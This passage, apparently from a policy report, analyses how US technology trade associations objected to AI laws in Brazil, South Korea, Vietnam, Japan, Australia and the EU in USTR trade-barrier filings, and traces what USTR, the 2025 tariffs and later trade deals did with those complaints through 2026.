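The copyright rules, by contrast, became stricter. The bill Pacheco introduced in 2023 did not require developers to pay for the works they used. Amendments in 2024 added that requirement, and the Senate kept it. Companies that train commercial models on protected works would have to pay the rightsholders at rates based partly on the developer's size, and rightsholders could refuse to let their works be used. Research institutions, libraries and museums would be exempt under certain conditions. The industry was right that this went further than EU law, under which developers must respect opt-outs but owe no general payment.

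Nobody knows whether the rule would drive generative AI out of Brazil, because it has never taken effect. The closest evidence comes from July 2024, when Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training its models on Brazilians' personal data, and Meta suspended its generative AI tools in the country. The authority lifted the order at the end of August after Meta agreed to changes, and Meta launched its AI assistant in Brazil on 9 October, eight days before CCIA filed. This suggests that a large company will withdraw features over a rule about training data, but will return once it can accept the terms. The rule therefore seems more likely to cause delays and bargaining than to leave Brazil without generative AI, although a permanent charge is a bigger obstacle than a temporary order.

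CCIA's entry also comes close to claiming unequal treatment, saying the bill would harm US companies "that compete with Chinese and other foreign providers". But a Chinese developer would owe the same payments as an American one, and CCIA did not point to any provision that exempts it. The Senate's text does treat rightsholders unequally, because it requires payment only to those who live in Brazil or in countries that give Brazilians equivalent rights. American authors could therefore go unpaid where Brazilian authors would be paid. A trade official might reasonably object to that, but technology companies had no reason to, as it reduces what they would owe.

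The bill went to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, in 2025. A special committee took it up but did not vote on it that year.

### South Korea, Vietnam, Japan and Australia

In its introduction to digital barriers, the National Foreign Trade Council alleged that some governments, which it did not name there, were writing AI rules that "focus on limiting foreign competition". Only one of the non-EU measures that the associations listed, a draft law, clearly fits that description.

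That draft was Vietnam's Digital Technology Industry Law. Both NFTC and CCIA noted that it would favor domestic products in investment, leasing and procurement. This is an allegation of worse treatment based on the draft's text, and it would be a sound national treatment argument if the preference applied to private buyers. Government purchasing is harder to challenge, because WTO rules on services exempt it from national treatment and Vietnam has not joined the separate WTO agreement on procurement. CCIA's other objections did not depend on nationality. It said that developers would have to monitor how customers used their technology, which it considered infeasible, and that officials could decide what "violates morality", which might lead to censorship of users' prompts.

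CCIA's complaints about the other three countries were weaker on this point:

| Country | Measure in October 2024 | What CCIA said about US companies | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI | The scope would "mostly capture" them | The government dropped the plan in December 2025 and chose to rely mainly on existing laws |
| Japan | Proposed basic law on responsible AI | Japan should not unfairly target them | Parliament passed a law to promote AI, without penalties, in May 2025 |
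| South Korea | Bill on the AI industry and trust | The bill did not discriminate by nationality or size | Parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024; it took effect on 22 January 2026 |

CCIA objected to the Australian government's proposal to treat all general-purpose models as high-risk because American companies made most of them. Like its earlier argument about the EU's computing threshold, this objection was about the rule's effects, since the rule would apply equally to an Australian model. CCIA also listed Australia's new expert group on copyright and AI but did not say what was wrong with it. It had no provision to complain about in Japan's bill, which it expected to resemble the White House's own voluntary commitments and executive order on AI. The law Japan passed was lighter than CCIA expected.

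South Korea stands out among these cases because CCIA later changed its position. In 2024 it described a bill that a National Assembly committee had advanced in February 2023, and objected only that "high-risk" was too broad and the duties unclear. CCIA seems not to have noticed that the bill had lapsed in May 2024, when the Assembly's term ended. The new Assembly started again and passed a law on 26 December, which the Hinrich Foundation's *Five things to watch in data governance in the Asia Pacific* describes as the first binding framework law on AI in the region.

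By the following August, CCIA, NFTC and three other associations were asking for Korea to postpone the Act or its enforcement and to consult American companies about the detailed rules. They made these requests to the US commerce secretary in CCIA's *Korea Digital Trade Multi association Letter to Sec. Lutnick* (2025). In October, CCIA (2025) listed the draft decree implementing the Act among measures that "unduly target and discriminate against U.S. firms".

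CCIA did not say in that statement what had made a neutral bill discriminatory. It was probably referring to the requirement that large foreign AI companies without an office in Korea appoint a local representative, which Korean companies do not need. The requirement does treat foreign companies differently, but complying costs little, and the EU AI Act has a similar rule. The maximum fine under the Korean Act is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. In late 2026, the Act was in force and that grace period had not ended.

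Vietnam passed its Digital Technology Industry Law in June 2025, then replaced the AI provisions with a separate AI law that took effect on 1 March 2026.

### Countries without an AI complaint

The associations barely mention India, China or the United Kingdom in their complaints about AI. CCIA has no entry for India or China under its heading on AI development. Under restrictions on internet content, it reported that India's government had told social media companies to remove deepfakes within 36 hours of a complaint. India had no general AI bill, and the Hinrich Foundation saw no clear path to one in 2025.

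NFTC's digital trade entry for the United Kingdom covers only the country's digital services tax, and its entry for Japan covers only platform regulation. On South Korea, NFTC complained about what it called discriminatory security rules, which keep American cloud companies out of government contracts, but not about AI.

Surprisingly, the filings left out China's rules on generative AI, which were already binding and stricter than anything in AIDA. Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to follow content rules and, in many cases, to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. NFTC wrote more than three pages on China's restrictions on cloud services, data and encryption without mentioning these requirements, and CTA's entry on China covers only data. This is probably because the leading American developers did not offer their chatbots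 in China and so had few sales there to lose, whereas Canada and Brazil were open markets where a new law could cost them money.

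## What USTR did with the complaints

The associations wrote their filings for USTR under Katherine Tai, but USTR published the report under Jamieson Greer, on 31 March 2025, ten weeks after Donald Trump returned to office. Greer reversed much of what the associations had opposed. According to JETRO's *US Multilateral Trade and Policy Developments* (2026), a monthly review from Japan's trade promotion agency, USTR restored its objections to discriminatory antitrust enforcement, local content rules and limits on cross-border data flows. Public Citizen's *2025 Annual USTR Report Resurrects Corporate Wishlist* (2025) called the reversal "a troubling regression".

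It is easy to say what changed for data rules but harder for AI, because USTR had never taken the EU AI Act off the list.

### The starting point in 2024

USTR's 2024 entry on the AI Act was only two sentences long, ending with the complaint about source code, and several readers missed it. The Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue, a forum of American and European consumer groups, welcomed the 2024 report in a statement (TACD 2024) that listed the AI Act and the Digital Services Act among the laws USTR had stopped mentioning, although the report still mentioned both. The Software & Information Industry Association criticised the report at length but acknowledged that USTR still raised concerns about elements of both laws (SIIA 2024).

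The mistake is understandable because USTR had put the AI Act under intellectual property, where few people would look for it. The EU chapter's digital trade section covered only digital services taxes and network usage fees, which European telecoms operators want large internet companies to pay.

In October 2024, neither NFTC nor CTA repeated USTR's complaint about source code, which was largely out of date by then. Under the adopted Act, authorities may see a high-risk system's source code only if they need it to check compliance and have exhausted other methods, and they must keep it confidential.

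USTR had been making NFTC's argument about standards for some time, but had not applied it to AI. In the 2024 report, it objected that products must follow European standards to be presumed lawful, even where an international standard is as strict or stricter. It added that CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies writing the AI Act's standards, generally keep non-EU nationals out of the drafting and give them no vote when they do take part.

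| Complaint about the AI Act in October 2024 | What USTR had already written in its 2024 EU chapter |
|---|---|
| European AI standards may differ from international ones (NFTC) | A long objection to EU-specific standards in general |
| The training-data summary may expose trade secrets (NFTC) | A complaint about source code, but nothing on training data |
| Copyright duties reach models trained outside the EU (NFTC) | Nothing |
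| Definitions, risk levels, high-risk duties and bans are unclear or unworkable (CTA) | Nothing |

The last three rows cover points that USTR could have taken from the filings. If USTR wrote about training data or copyright in 2025, it was making a point that was in NFTC's filing but not in its own 2024 entry. A sentence about source code would only show that USTR had kept its earlier text.

### AI in the 2025 report

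NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, was pleased with the result. In *Trump's USTR Puts America First* (2025), it named the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act (DMA) as the most notable measures USTR had addressed and described the AI Act as a new entry.

That last claim is wrong, because the Act was in the 2024 report. NetChoice may have meant that the Act was new to the digital trade section. That would be a real change, because USTR would then be objecting to the Act as a restriction on selling AI services as well as a risk to trade secrets. But NetChoice's comparison is unreliable on such details. NetChoice also wrote that the 2024 section on EU digital trade covered data transfers under the EU's privacy law, but that section didn't mention them.

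CCIA was equally pleased but did not mention AI in its press release. CCIA (2025) highlighted data localization, platform regulation, link taxes (payments to news publishers), and taxes or rules aimed narrowly at US companies. Its own filing in October 2024 had included restrictions on AI services among the key barriers. USTR may have written more about AI than CCIA chose to praise, but CCIA had good reason to publicize any success, and it publicized only successes on older issues.

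There is less evidence that the complaints about other countries' bills had any effect. NetChoice also compared the 2024 and 2025 entries for Canada, China and the United Kingdom, and reported no AI law in any of them. Canada had little left to list because AIDA had lapsed in January.

### Why a mention is weak evidence of influence

If USTR did give the AI Act a longer and harsher entry in 2025, it might have done so without the industry filings. The report covered 2024, when the Act went from a draft to a law in force, so USTR's staff had to rewrite the entry anyway. The new administration also disliked foreign regulation of American technology companies on principle. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

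Old reports are another possible source. The consumer groups welcomed the 2024 report partly because they believed USTR had "dropped" the AI Act from it, which suggests that an earlier edition had criticised the Act too. If so, officials who wanted tougher language in 2025 could have reused language from earlier reports, as they evidently did for many of the data rules.

Similar wording is better evidence that USTR used a filing than the mere presence of an entry, and copied mistakes are the best evidence. An official working from the legal texts would be unlikely to repeat CTA's outdated point about "error-free datasets" or CCIA and NFTC's understated maximum fine for AIDA, so finding either in the NTE Report would strongly suggest that it came from a filing.

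Even that would not show that the filings in the October docket persuaded officials. CCIA had since sent the new administration a list of priorities and filed further comments with USTR. The associations made the same arguments to officials in so many ways that it may be impossible to tell which one worked.

### The March docket and the tariffs

Those further comments were part of a second proceeding, docket USTR-2025-0001, which USTR opened to carry out two of Trump's memoranda on trade. USTR asked the public to comment by 11 March 2025 on unfair practices and "non-reciprocal" trade arrangements. The stakes were higher than in the NTE round because USTR would use the answers to recommend remedies to the President. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on Foreign Trade Barriers USTR* called the NTE Report the "obvious starting point" for this work. This reasoning was slightly circular,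 since the Chamber also noted that the report already contained many of the business community's views.

On 12 March, a group of associations sent a letter urging the US government to deter foreign AI rules. The Chamber took the argument to Congress in May, when Sean Heather, its head of international regulatory affairs, testified about the EU AI Act at a House subcommittee hearing on how the United States should regulate AI. Public Citizen had warned the previous autumn that companies use trade complaints in this way.

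USTR published the NTE Report two days before Trump was due to announce new tariffs, which officials had said would depend partly on the extent of foreign barriers, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *USTR Enumerates Foreign Trade Barriers Ahead of Tariff Announcement* (2025). Trump held up a copy at the announcement on 2 April and called it a "special book" of other countries' barriers, according to St. Louis's *Trump's Updated "Special Book"* (2026). St. Louis, who directs Public Citizen's trade programme, argues that Trump then used the threat of tariffs to push countries into agreements aimed at many of the listed policies.

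The list influenced the tariff rates less than the ceremony suggested. The administration divided the US goods deficit with each country by US imports from that country, then halved the result, with a minimum of 10 percent. The formula did not include foreign regulations, so the EU's rate of 20 percent would have been the same without its AI law.

Trump ended the tariffs on 24 February 2026, four days after the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law behind them does not let a president impose tariffs. Section 301 then became a more important route for anyone who wanted the government to retaliate against a foreign regulation. But the Section 301 investigations that JETRO connects with the next NTE Report were about industrial overcapacity and forced labor. An investigation of Brazil that USTR had opened in July 2025 did cover digital trade, but it focused on the treatment of social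 media and payment companies rather than on Bill 2338.

### The trade deals and the EU's answer

The EU refused to negotiate over the AI Act in its 2025 trade talks with Washington. The Washington Examiner's *EU tech rules off limits in Trump trade deal* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, as saying that the AI Act, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act were "not part of trade negotiations from our side".

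The outcome broadly supports what Virkkunen said. In late July, Trump and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen reached a framework deal that averted a 30 percent US tariff and EU countermeasures on up to €93 billion of American exports. They set out the details in a joint statement on 21 August. Covington's *US EU trade framework outcome and next steps* (2026) notes that the deal has no binding legal text, which leaves room for conflicting readings.

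In the joint statement, both sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU confirmed that it would not adopt or maintain network usage fees. It also said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips, but it made no commitment on the AI Act.

Network usage fees were one of the two subjects in the digital trade section of USTR's 2024 EU chapter, so a trade deal did address a complaint from the NTE Report. But the concession was easy for the EU to make, because the Commission had already decided not to go ahead with the fees after a public consultation, as USTR noted in the same report. A concession on the AI Act would have been harder, because it was a law in force that the Commission had spent years negotiating.

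In December 2025, days after the Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, Greer said the trade deal had language on "no discrimination against US digital actors" and on fair treatment, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Greer 'Disappointed' in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal* (2025). The published statement is vaguer. Even on Greer's reading, the promise would not cover most of the AI Act, whose duties apply to European and American companies alike. An American official would have to argue that those duties weigh more heavily on American companies in practice, or cite the few provisions that single out foreign companies, such as the duty to appoint a representative.

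In its AI omnibus that November, the Commission proposed delaying the Act's high-risk duties. US pressure may have helped, but the technical standards were late and European companies also wanted more time, so the delay is not good evidence of a concession to the US.

In a joint fact sheet of November 2025, South Korea promised not to discriminate against US companies in its digital laws. The two governments listed network usage fees and platform regulation as examples, but not the AI Basic Act. The agreement Malaysia signed in October 2025 comes closer to AI regulation because it bars Malaysia from demanding source code as a condition of doing business, though regulators can still request it in a specific investigation. USTR's 2024 complaint about the EU AI Act also concerned source code, but the agreement with Malaysia does not bind the EU.

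By April 2026 Greer was in talks with the Commission about the DMA rather than the AI Act. He called them the first real discussions on the subject, according to ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026). ITIF, a Washington think tank that often defends the technology industry, proposes a Section 301 investigation of the DMA if the talks fail. The DMA is an easier target than the AI Act because most of the companies it covers are American.

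SIIA argued in 2024 that USTR should list every barrier and then choose which ones to fight, much as a prosecutor chooses cases. In its dealings with the EU, the government has so far chosen to fight barriers other than AI laws.

### The 2026 round

In September 2025, USTR opened docket USTR-2025-0016, which holds 167 submissions. In the 2024 report, USTR said that its list of foreign trade barriers helps advance the interests of American workers. In the new notice, published in the Federal Register (2025), it said instead that the list helps ensure that trade is "fair and reciprocal".

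AI was more prominent in the industry's filings this time. CCIA listed 516 barriers in 61 countries and had a new category for AI rules, though it was small. For the EU, CCIA counted more than three times as many restrictions on internet content as AI rules. In its introduction, the Consumer Technology Association listed AI measures among the barriers it wanted USTR to address. The National Foreign Trade Council's *2026 National Trade Estimate (NTE) Comments* (2025) devoted about 16 pages to the EU.

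The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre that is generally sceptical of technology regulation, put a number on the AI Act, which NFTC and CTA had not done the year before. It listed the Act among several EU measures that it said each cost major US technology firms more than $100 million a year in direct compliance, or were likely to. This is better than having no figure, but USTR wants to know how much more Americans would export if the barrier disappeared. Compliance costs don't measure that, because a company can spend heavily on compliance without losing a sale, while a small company that stays out of the EU because of the Act loses sales without spending anything on compliance.

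USTR published the 2026 report on 31 March 2026. It covered 63 markets and was much longer than its recent predecessors. Much of the new material concerned tax. JETRO found statements on value added taxes for 56 economies, up from one in 2025. These taxes apply to domestic and imported goods alike. USTR wrote in the foreword that listing a tax did not necessarily express a view on it, and JETRO concludes that the agency had not settled on a reason for calling these taxes discriminatory.

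To list a foreign measure in 2024, Tai wanted evidence that the government's public purpose was a pretext. Two years later USTR was listing ordinary consumption taxes without deciding what was wrong with them. The standard had fallen so far that an AI law could easily be listed, so a listing is weak evidence that the law restricts trade.

Neither the government nor the industry emphasized AI regulation when presenting the report. USTR (2026) did not mention AI in its press release, which was mostly about the new reciprocal trade agreements. CCIA (2026) welcomed the report's attention to digital services taxes, platform regulation, data localization, cloud restrictions, local content quotas and payments for news.

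One new entry did concern AI. USTR added South Korea's procurement policies for AI infrastructure to its complaints, according to the Korea Economic Institute of America's *Q1 2026 U.S.-Korea Trade, Investment, and Diplomacy Ledger* (2026). This complaint is about who may sell to the Korean government, so it is closer to NFTC's 2024 objection to Korea's rules on government cloud contracts than to CCIA's later campaign against the AI Basic Act.

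### The Coupang petition

CTA's filing from the 2026 round also became Exhibit 8 in a Section 301 case against South Korea. The case involves Coupang, a US-based online retailer that does most of its business in Korea. Coupang reported a data breach in November 2025, and several Korean regulators and the National Assembly began investigating it. In January 2026 two American investors in the company, Greenoaks and Altimeter, petitioned USTR to investigate Korea's conduct.

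Any interested person may file such a petition, but it has to show that a foreign practice is unjustifiable, unreasonable or discriminatory and that it burdens US commerce. A trade association's filing can support a petition by suggesting that the grievance is wider than one company's. CTA's filing can do little more than that here, because it was submitted on 30 October 2025, before Coupang had reported the breach, so it could not have described the investigations that the petition was about. It was also an industry's own account of its complaints, which nobody had tested.

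The case is about data security and the treatment of one retailer, and AI regulation is at most background. But a company objecting to Korea's AI Basic Act could use the same procedure and attach the same kind of exhibit.

In July 2026 the House Judiciary Committee published an interim report that found that Korea's regulatory practices discriminate against US businesses. Korea has replied that its investigations follow domestic law and do not discriminate. After the committee's report, the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, described the dispute in *U.S.-South Korea Bilateral Trade Relations*. USTR had still not opened an investigation by then.
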